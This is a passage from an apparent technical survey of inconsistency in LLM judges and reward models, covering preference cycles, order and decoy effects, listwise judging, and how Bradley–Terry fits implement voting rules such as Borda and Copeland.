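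The closest match to a GRPO group comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*. They sampled ten responses per problem from one model, Llama 3 70B, and had other models compare them. With GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of the groups contained a cycle on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 38% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. A large share of groups can contain a cycle even when few triples are cyclic, because ten responses form 120 triples. If GPT-4o picked a winner in every pair, an average of 0.64 cyclic triples per group, or about 0.5% of triples, would be enough to produce the 64% figure. Responses to the same programming problem may also be equally correct, in which case the judge has no good reason to prefer one to another.

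*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, an average of 18.3% of sets of three responses and 44.7% of sets of four contained a violation of transitivity. For overall quality, on a different mix of questions, the shares were 7.2% for sets of four and 15.2% for sets of five. GPT-4o did worse, at 11.7% and 24.3%. Wang and colleagues compared each pair in both orders, recorded a tie if the verdicts differed, and counted inconsistent ties as violations. Most violations involved ties.

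Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, counted individual responses, which gives even higher numbers. They drew an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison, and arrows in both directions if the verdict changed with the order of presentation. A response counted if it was in a group of three or more where every response can be reached from every other by following arrows, unless the group consisted only of ties. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 67.96% of responses were in one of these non-transitive groups.

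That doesn't mean that two thirds of responses were in a cycle of clear preferences. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that its verdict between the best and the worst depends on which it sees first. The other 20 of the 21 pairs fit the ranking, but all seven responses count as non-transitive because the inconsistent pair is a two-way arrow that connects the bottom of the ranking to the top.

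Cycles can also be measured among whole models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all 805 instructions, they found no cycle among their 20 models. When they used a single comparison per pair and a random order of presentation, they found one in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over prompts hides most of the inconsistency on individual prompts, which matters in training because a policy receives its rewards prompt by prompt.

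Even without cycles, the ranking of models depended on the choice of baseline. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the opponent, and only 20% of models kept the same position throughout. The 60/40 example shows why no cycle is necessary. Against C, B wins 100% of the time and A wins 60%, so B ranks first. Against B, A wins 60% of the time and B ties with itself, so A ranks first. (Exact positions are a harsh test, since two nearly equal models can swap places over a tiny difference.)

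### Scores that contradict comparisons

A judge's verdicts can also conflict across formats, when it scores one response higher but prefers the other in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues had judges score responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two formats conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. These figures are upper limits on how often a lower-scored response wins, because they also include pairs that tied in one format but not the other, and equal scores are common on a five-point scale.

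Tripathi and colleagues found one reason for such conflicts, which is that style affects pairwise verdicts more than separate scores. They told a model to make the responses that the judge had rejected more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. Pairwise verdicts then flipped about 35% of the time, compared with about 9% for verdicts based on separate scores. They therefore recommend scoring responses separately.

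Scores may be more stable partly because they are less sensitive to any difference, good or bad. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well. Separate scores were identical for 85% to 93% of these pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. Ties were correct in this test, but a judge that gives the same score to most of a group gives GRPO little to learn from. A pairwise judge provides a signal for nearly every pair, but when the responses are equally good, the signal reflects style or chance, and such verdicts can easily form cycles.

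### Noise, order effects and persistent cycles

The order in which a study presents responses can strongly affect the rate of cycles it measures. Consider a judge that always picks whichever response comes first. If the researchers present A, B and C in a fixed order, with A always before B and C, and B always before C, the judge will never produce a cycle. If they randomize the order for each pair, it will produce cycles 25% of the time. If they use both orders and treat disagreements as ties, every pair will be a tie, which is transitive. Gupta and Kumar do not describe swapping the order, so position bias could have raised or lowered their rates.

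Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on the order, so averaging moved many verdicts into the tie band.

The best evidence on whether cycles remain without position bias comes from Xu and colleagues' set of three similar models. GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles on 805 instructions. Of these, 22 came from the 588 instructions where at least one of the three verdicts changed with the order of the responses, a rate of 3.7%. The other 217 instructions, where all three verdicts were the same in both orders, produced one cycle, a rate of 0.5%. When the researchers gave the judge a checklist for each instruction, there were no cycles in 227 instructions. Xu and colleagues conclude that position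 bias is not the only cause of cycles. They may well be right, but for this set of models and the standard prompt, their evidence is a cycle on a single instruction.

The 0.5% probably understates how often cycles persist, because verdicts that stay the same in both orders tend to be on pairs that are easy to judge. Some of the 22 other cycles might also persist over many more comparisons, but testing this takes far more repetition than these studies used. If a judge gets each pair right 70% of the time, single verdicts form a cycle in 21% of triples. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces this only to 17%, whereas taking the majority of 21 verdicts reduces it to under 3%. When two responses are exactly equal, the majority is equally likely to favor either one, however many times the judge repeats the comparison.

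A cycle that survives repetition isn't necessarily meaningful either. A judge at temperature zero gives almost the same answer every time, so it may repeat a mistake on one pair however many samples are taken. That mistake has nothing to do with competing criteria or the several latent orderings discussed earlier. The distinction matters less for training, since the policy will respond to a fixed mistake as readily as to a real preference.

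Most of the intransitivity in these studies therefore seems to come from near-ties and order effects. For the stronger judges, strict cycles occur in a few percent of triples at most, and the share would probably be smaller if each comparison were repeated many times in both orders. But even a rate of 1% would produce, on average, about one cycle for every two groups of eight responses.

### Repairs and what they discard

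Some repairs change how a judge's verdicts are turned into a ranking, without changing the judge. Xu and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's fixed baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They report that, with a correction for response length, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of human votes, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means that four more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order as on the leaderboard. Another version matches each new model with about five opponents of similar strength, instead of 19, and performs almost as well.

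The tournament makes rankings depend less on a single opponent, but it doesn't make the judge more consistent. The Bradley–Terry fit also discards any cyclic part of the results.

*TrustJudge* adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders of presentation and picks the outcome with the largest total, rather than declaring a tie when the two verdicts differ. This reduced the share of sets of five with a violation from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o. Agreement with human-checked labels rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. *TrustJudge* also has the judge score on a finer scale and averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. This cut Llama's conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%.

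The method gets much of its consistency by breaking ties, which also discards information. Suppose a judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first, but only 0.2 when B comes first. The totals are 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so A wins, and the output doesn't show that the verdict depended mainly on position. If the two responses are equally good, training on the verdict will reinforce an arbitrary difference.

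*ELSPR* removes inconsistent verdicts from the data used to train a judge. Within each non-transitive component, it ranks responses by their number of wins and drops every verdict that contradicts this ranking, which leaves about 80% of the data. Yu and colleagues trained judges based on Qwen2.5-7B on the full and the filtered data. Filtering reduced the share of responses in non-transitive components from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

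In the version published in 2026, Yu and colleagues also report that human annotators agreed on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the retained data. This supports their view that the discarded comparisons are ambiguous. However, raters are also most likely to be divided on ambiguous comparisons, so discarding them removes some of that division from the judge's training data. The filter ranks by number of wins, which is a voting rule known as Copeland's rule, so it resolves disagreements before training starts.

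*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu et al., 2026) presents PGED, a method that combines several judges' verdicts and then removes cycles. It adds up the verdicts as weighted arrows and looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. Finding the exact minimum is hard for large groups, so PGED approximates it. The idea is close to Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that overrules the fewest votes.

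In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question and the method picked the best. Combining the verdicts of three small judges gave an average score of 54.87 across five benchmarks without removing cycles, and 56.05 with cycles removed. The best single judge scored 52.73, so combining judges raised the score more than removing cycles did. Hu and colleagues prove that, given enough judges, the method recovers the true preferences with high probability. The proof assumes that a true acyclic order exists and that the judges make independent mistakes, each wrong less than half the time. The guarantee doesn't apply if the judges share a bias or if a cycle reflects real disagreement among people.

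Gupta and Kumar had so few cycles to remove that removing them did not improve agreement with human rankings overall. They computed the exact minimum for their summary rankings. Compared with simple win rates, this put one more of the 28 pairs in the human order for Llama and one fewer for GPT-4o mini, and it made no difference for the other two judges.

Filtering a large training set can remove cycles even when the filter has another purpose. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on 26 million of them. In the large-scale stage of selection, they kept pairs without further checks if their best existing reward model was confident enough in the labels. That model assigns scalar scores, so labels that all agree with it cannot form a cycle. At least one comparison in any cycle must therefore fail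 this check and go through further annotation or filtering, even if the original raters were sure of it.

### Newer judges and trained pairwise models

The judges in these studies date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for the judges that developers use in late 2026. Within a family, larger models were usually more consistent. In *TrustJudge*, 54.7% of sets of five contained a violation when the 3-billion-parameter Llama was the judge, compared with 37.0% for the 8-billion one and 15.2% for the 70-billion one. But the rate was 64.0% for a version of the 8-billion model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues suggest that training focused on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge.

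Reasoning before a verdict had mixed effects in the AlpacaEval experiments too. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning first, the number of instructions on which all three verdicts were the same in both orders rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. One possible explanation is that a judge that has argued for an answer gives it a probability near 1, so when the two orders disagree, their average is close to one half and tiny differences decide the winner. Newer judges often reason at length, so their greater capability may not mean fewer cycles.

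There is even less evidence about trained pairwise reward models. The closest case here is the Qwen2.5-7B judge in *ELSPR*, which was trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max rather than from people. When the training data was unfiltered, 64.3% of responses fell in non-transitive components, compared with 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max, which suggests that training can pass on a judge's inconsistencies. The earlier tests of the General Preference Model used constructed cycles, so they don't measure how often cycles arise on ordinary data. To measure how often a model trained on ordinary human comparisons produces cycles, researchers would need it to compare every pair among several responses to the same prompt, in both orders if order can affect its verdicts.

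## Verdicts that change with the other options shown

A judge's verdict on a single pair can change when other responses appear beside it, which is called context dependence. This differs from a cycle, which is a conflict between verdicts on different pairs. Suppose a judge ranks A above B when it reads only those two, but ranks B first, A second and C third when it reads all three. Each ranking is transitive, so counting cycles would not detect the change. Conversely, a judge that reads only two responses at a time may produce cycles, but its verdict on A against B cannot depend on C, because C is not in its input.

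*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) tested five models for both faults. The models ranked the four answers to each exam question, then ranked the remaining three after one was removed. GPT-4o had the lowest score for transitivity in pairwise comparisons (89 out of 100, against 94 to 97 for the others), yet its rankings changed least when an answer was removed. When the removed answer was a wrong one, GPT-4o's rankings scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the original order, compared with 65 to 77 for the other models. Part of this change is unrelated to the missing answer, since relabelling the four answers alone lowered GPT-4o's similarity to 92.5.

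### Luce's condition

The standard condition comes from the Luce model discussed earlier, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. If option $i$ has weight $v_i$, the probability of choosing it from a set $S$ is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{v_A}{v_B}$$

The odds of A against B are therefore the same in every set that contains both. This is Luce's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Arrow's condition of the same name applies to collective rankings and comes up later.)

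The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 with an example now usually told with buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Luce's formula gives each option one third, so the car's share falls from a half to a third. More plausibly, the car keeps its half and the buses get a quarter each. The odds of the car against the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's condition, so a violation is not always a mistake.

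Adding an option can change the odds between two others even if every rater still ranks those two the same way. In the 60/40 example, if A and C are the only options, 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose C. When B is also available, the 40% all choose B, so the odds of A against C go from 60:40 to 60:0.

Regularity is a weaker condition, under which adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Any population of raters with fixed rankings satisfies it, because a rater who picks A from the larger set would also pick it from the smaller one. If adding an option makes A more likely to be chosen, a mixture of fixed rankings, such as the latent orderings discussed earlier, cannot explain the change.

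### Decoys and compromises

Experiments with decoys test for this. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. In one prompt, nurse A has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while nurse B has six and three. The decoy, C, has two and five, which is worse than A on both counts but better than B on patient care. Nobody should hire C, so under Luce's condition adding C should barely change the choice between A and B. Instead, adding such a decoy made the models more likely to choose the candidate who was better than the decoy on both counts, in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4. This attraction effect violates regularity. A prompt that warned about decoys did not remove it.

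GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes a moderate one more likely to be chosen. For example, adding a candidate with one year of the first kind of experience and eight of the second makes A the moderate option.

An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), measured how much more often a model chose a target product when a decoy was present, using products that differed in price and quality. For GPT-4 the increase was 38 percentage points when the target was the more expensive product, but a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was the cheaper one. The paper also reports that instruction tuning generally strengthens such biases, but its decoy results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A model that ignores the options' content picks the target half the time from two options and a third of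 the time from three, so it scores −17 points. The untuned GPT-3 model scored −15 and −17, and it nearly always chose the last option. When tuning moves such a score toward zero, the model may only have begun to respond to the content.

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, studied a task closer to a reward judge's. Nine models rated the credibility of three articles about COVID-19 treatments in a single prompt. An obviously false article could raise the rating of a subtler piece of misinformation, and did so across more topics and conditions than with human raters. Larger and newer models were better at recognizing misinformation but also more prone to the effect. The target's rating depended on the other articles shown, but the decoy may not explain the whole difference, because the control condition replaced it with an unrelated and often credible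 article that may have made the target look worse.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models that are now old. It also found similarity effects, in which a new option takes its share mainly from options like it. The larger studies from 2026 change the option set or the surrounding text in other ways and do not repeat the dominated-decoy design on current models.

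### A pre-registered test of a hosted model

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested Luce's condition directly on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code in advance, then made 299,463 calls to the model. The tasks were to identify what a customer wanted or what a news story was about.

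For each text, A was the correct label and B the strongest wrong one. The researchers added a third option and measured the shift in $\ln(P(A)/P(B))$, which should be zero under Luce's condition. They balanced the order of A and B. Because Jev's answers vary between identical calls, they ran each set twice and subtracted the variation between repeats from the squared shift. The table gives the typical size of the remaining shift on the two customer-intent datasets, and its average direction when the new option came last.

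| Added option | Typical shift | Average shift toward A |
|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated field | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same field | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to A | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to B | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Variation between repeats was 0.15 to 0.17 on the same scale. A shift of 0.2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 0.5 by about 1.65. The unrelated labels received at most 0.1% of the probability but still moved the odds. On the banking dataset, adding a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 15% of cases, adding any other kind of option changed it in 5% to 6%, and repeating the identical call changed it in 1%.

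The paraphrase is a version of the blue bus. Before the researchers added it, A averaged 0.656 and B 0.344.

| | A | B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Full substitution, as with the buses | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

A kept nearly all of its probability, as the car should. But the two wordings of B did not split B's probability equally, so Jev did not treat them as interchangeable.

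The distortion grew as the list got longer. The typical shift was 0.35 to 0.39 with 8 options, 0.60 to 0.83 with 64, and 0.80 to 1.02 with 255, depending on whether the extra labels came from the same field. A shift of 1 could move a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each option almost eliminated the verdict's dependence on the other options, but choosing the option with the highest yes-probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than Jev's usual method. Scoring options separately need not reduce accuracy on short lists. Kev-4B, a smaller model that works this way, got 74.7% of the closely contested cases right with two options, compared with Jev's 72.9%, but it was less accurate than Jev with 255 options.

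Rajput and colleagues conclude that similar options take support from each other rather than producing an attraction effect. That holds for their labels, but none of the options they added was a dominated decoy, so the result does not contradict the hiring study. They also tested only one version of one model, and the shifts come from the quarter of items on which A and B each received at least 5%. The most important limitation for reward models is that Jev was choosing among short labels with one correct answer. It is still unknown whether a judge of long responses would show shifts of the same size.

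### Cues and deployment context

A judge's verdict can also change when the options stay the same but the surrounding text changes. Luce's condition does not cover this broader kind of context dependence. The 2026 studies of it measured models' own choices, not the verdicts of reward models.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than as routine. Neither using a larger model nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect, and it remained strong in frontier models. Changing the recommendation may be reasonable, since a buyer who wants a treat probably cares more about quality.

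Some of the shifts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) are harder to defend. Five models made over 1.2 million pairwise choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. When they compared countries on traits such as culture or life expectancy, 37% of the tests between two contexts showed a significant difference. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when the researchers only paraphrased the prompt. The models also chose among 50 outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money. Their overall ranking of these outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the implied exchange rate between two outcomes varied by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair.

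If reward judges behave similarly, the wording of their instructions could change which responses training favours. A response's reward can also vary from one group to the next depending on the other responses in the group. The wording would not cause this variation, because all responses to a prompt normally share the same instructions.

### Judges that read the whole group

Listwise judges, which read many responses together, are attractive for group-based training. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that they have the most context for each verdict, and that the computation they need grows with the number of responses rather than the number of pairs.

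*Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a listwise reward for a group of $K$ responses. The judge ranks them, and the response in position $p_i$, counting from 0 for the best, receives

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{2p_i}{K-1}$$

In a group of four, the rewards from first place to last are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. The same response can earn 1 in a weak group and −1 in a strong one, even if the judge has one fixed ranking of all possible responses. A context-dependent judge adds a second problem, because the order of responses A and B may depend on the other two responses in the group. If A is one place ahead of B in one group and one place behind in another, its lead of 2/3 becomes a deficit of 2/3. A scalar reward model that scores each response separately avoids both problems, at least until the algorithm computes advantages.

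Tripathi and colleagues measured such reversals on UltraFeedback responses. They had Llama 3 models rank A and B together with either C or D, keeping A and B in the same positions. When the third response came last, swapping C for D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of samples for the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When the third response came first, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%. Jev's odds also moved more when a similar option or paraphrase came first. Tripathi and colleagues did not repeat runs of the same set, so ordinary randomness may account for some of the reversals.

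*Judged in Company* (2026) separates the two better, using tasks in which a model judges a batch of items for harm or grades them. Between 24.5% and 49.9% of items did not get the same decision in all six batches, but much of that could be noise or the effect of order. By a stricter count, 2.5% to 5.2% of items got one decision in two orders of one batch and a different decision in two orders of another. Chance can produce this pattern too, but in all ten cases a statistical model with no main effect of batch membership predicted fewer such items than were observed.

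Few measurements exist of listwise judges used in training, and the available one tests only whether rewards are consistent over repeated calls on the same responses. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge ranks all of a prompt's responses that pass an automatic check. The average variance of its rewards over repeated calls was 0.016, compared with 0.026 when it scored responses separately, a reduction of 37.6%. This is an advantage if the two reward scales are comparable. But the groups stayed fixed, so a judge could have zero variance and still reverse its ranking of two responses whenever a third changed. To detect that, researchers would have to keep two responses, replace the rest of the group, and compare how often the judge reverses them with how often it does so over repeated calls on an unchanged group.

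Random shifts in a judge's ratings average out over many groups and mostly add noise to the gradient, but systematic shifts do not average out. If a judge lowers its rating of B when the group contains paraphrases of B, as Jev did with labels, then B's average reward depends on how often the current policy writes those paraphrases. That average can change during training even though B and the judge stay the same.

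## The voting rule inside a fitted reward model

When a reward model scores each response separately, the presence of C in a group can't change how the model ranks A and B. But raters' labels conflict, and fitting one score per response to them resolves the conflicts by a particular voting rule before any group exists.

### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Take one prompt and suppose that there are unlimited comparisons, that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from a distribution $D$, and that the model can give each response any reward at all. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted rewards then rank responses by their Borda score against $D$. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

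$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]$$

Consider how the loss changes with the reward of a single response $y$. Each opponent $z$ contributes two terms, one for the raters who prefer $y$ and one for those who prefer $z$. Adding their derivatives gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

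At the minimum this derivative is zero, so for every response that $D$ can produce,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for it. The fitted model therefore predicts every response's average win rate correctly, even if it mispredicts individual pairs.

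The right side is the function $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ evaluated at $t = r(y)$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, $f$ is too, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the 60/40 example, with comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, solving these equations gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| | Share of raters | Fitted model's prediction |
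|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The model's predictions average 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, which are their Borda scores. But the model predicts that most raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. More data would not correct this, because the proof assumes unlimited data. With the KL weight of 0.05 used earlier, B's lead in reward multiplies its odds against A by more than 400.

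The ranking also depends on $D$. B comes first only if C makes up more than 20% of the responses drawn for comparison. If C is rarer than that, A comes first, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Later sections cover reweighting the fit to limit the effect of copies, and drawing opponents from the current policy. If developers match each response with opponents of similar quality instead of drawing them independently, different responses face different opponents, and a higher average win rate no longer guarantees a higher reward.

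The central equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo and then to Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech. All of them assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated this result for what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the criterion for comparison. Anthropic's early preference dataset combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a model trained on both is not given the criterion used for each pair. The paper adds a small penalty on squared rewards, which does not change the Borda order, because the plain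 loss may have no minimum when some preferences are unanimous.

They contrast this with fitting numerical ratings by least squares, which recovers each response's average utility. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about a grant for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes. If including the information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 0.9 for the other 20%, average utility rises by 0.1, but the comparisons show only an 80–20 vote against including it.

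### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This looks like noise reduction, but it changes the voting rule. Each $P(y \succ z)$ becomes 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of opponents that it beats by majority vote, and the fit follows Copeland's rule. In the 60/40 example A beats both other responses, B beats only C, and C beats neither, so the fit now puts A first. (It needs the penalty on squared rewards here, since otherwise the rewards would move apart forever.)

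How much the rule changes depends on how many raters label each pair. With one label per pair, there is no majority to take, so the rule remains Borda. Now suppose a new panel of three labels each comparison. The majority prefers A to B 64.8% of the time, and over many panels A scores 0.648 and B scores 0.676, so B still comes first. With panels of five, A leads by 0.683 to 0.659.

Copeland's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. It would still choose A over B if the raters were split 51–49 in A's favour.

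### When the reward has to be a function of features

So far, each response could have any reward. A real reward model computes its scores from features, using the same parameters for every response, so it can score responses that no rater has seen. In a simple design, a pretrained language model turns each response into a feature vector $\phi(y)$, and training fits only the weights $\theta$ in $r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$.

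Under this restriction, the fitted reward can rank $y'$ above $y$ even when every rater prefers $y$. An unrestricted fit would rank $y$ higher, because $y$ does at least as well against every opponent and has a higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear fit can fail in this way for a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, even when each rater's own ranking comes from a linear reward. The fit may also contradict majorities that some other linear reward would have matched on every pair.

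To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose each response has two features, 60% of raters judge by $x_1 + x_2$, and 40% judge by $-x_1$. Three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in reverse, so every pair splits 60–40. The best fit spaces the rewards evenly, giving a reward of about $0.27\,x_1$ with no weight on $x_2$. Now suppose each response also has a near-copy, so close that the fit barely changes, and the copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.001, 0.002). Both groups prefer this copy to the original by 0.001, but its fitted reward is lower.

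Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When raters disagree, the loss penalizes large reward gaps in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons influence those weights most when they point in common directions or involve responses with very different features. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has almost no influence.

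Choosing the wrong one of two near-copies does little harm in itself. A bigger problem in this example is that the fitted reward gives no weight to $x_2$, although 60% of raters value it and nobody objects to it. Reinforcement learning on that reward would miss an improvement that harms no one.

Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences can reverse a unanimous one, so majority labels do not solve the problem. They propose a rule that builds the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this takes on the order of $m^2$ linear feasibility checks for $m$ responses. The rule respects both unanimity and consistent majorities, but it searches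 over rankings, so developers cannot simply substitute it for the loss in an ordinary training run.

Hollender and Kraiczy looked for ways to fix the problem without changing the loss. They show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on the parameters. These are worst cases, and the counterexample needs more responses as the model becomes more flexible, with $d(d+1)+2$ needed for polynomials of degree $d$. A large reward model may well be flexible enough to avoid the problem on one prompt, but it has to share that flexibility among all its prompts.

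Changing the data works better, at least in theory. If the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and point uniformly in all directions, a linear fit respects unanimity, even on pairs outside the training data. With the Bradley–Terry loss, $\theta$ then points along a weighted average of the raters' own directions, so any change they all like raises the reward. In the example above, the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be in a ratio of about 0.02 to 0.42, and the near-copy would correctly rank above the original. Real comparison data are far from uniform, and even with uniform data the fit can contradict consistent majorities. The result is mainly a reason to consider the directions of feature differences when choosing or reweighting comparisons.

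Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and minimize the total correction needed to satisfy the axioms. When majorities form a cycle, they drop enough majority constraints to break it. This always succeeds on the responses in the data, but a new response has no correction, so only the linear part can be used in training. They therefore propose a second method that also penalizes the linear part for the comparisons it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences labeled by individual annotators, its linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

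### How much welfare the rule can lose

Unanimity and majority consistency concern rankings. A developer may care more about how useful the responses are on average, which comparisons don't fully reveal. In the 60/40 example, suppose the larger camp values A at 1 and the smaller camp values B at 1 and A at 0. If the larger camp values B at 0.9, average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. If it values B at 0.1, B's average falls to 0.46 and A is better, even though each camp ranks the responses the same way in both cases.

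Distortion measures the worst such loss. Let $u_i(y)$, between 0 and 1, be the utility of response $y$ to user $i$, and let $W(\pi)$ be the average utility of policy $\pi$ over users. The distortion of a method is

$$\sup \frac{\max_{\pi'} W(\pi')}{W(\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the method produces and the supremum runs over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

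Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out this quantity for training on comparisons. They assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, so that user $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_i(y) - u_i(y')))$. A larger $\eta$ makes choices follow utility more reliably. Some loss is unavoidable under this model, as an example with $\eta = 5$ shows. In it, 20% of users get utility 1 from response $a$ and 0 from the others, while 80% get 0 from $a$ and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always votes for $a$, but the majority votes against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, $a$ wins almost exactly half the time against any other response, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. No method could reliably identify $a$ from one comparison per user.

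In general, with one comparison per user and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$d(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Several comparisons per user could in principle reveal more, but the same limit applies to Borda, maximal lotteries and any other rule that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses every majority vote.

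Maximal lotteries reach this limit exactly, by a short argument. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at zero and flattens out, so straight lines bound it. Averaging over users gives

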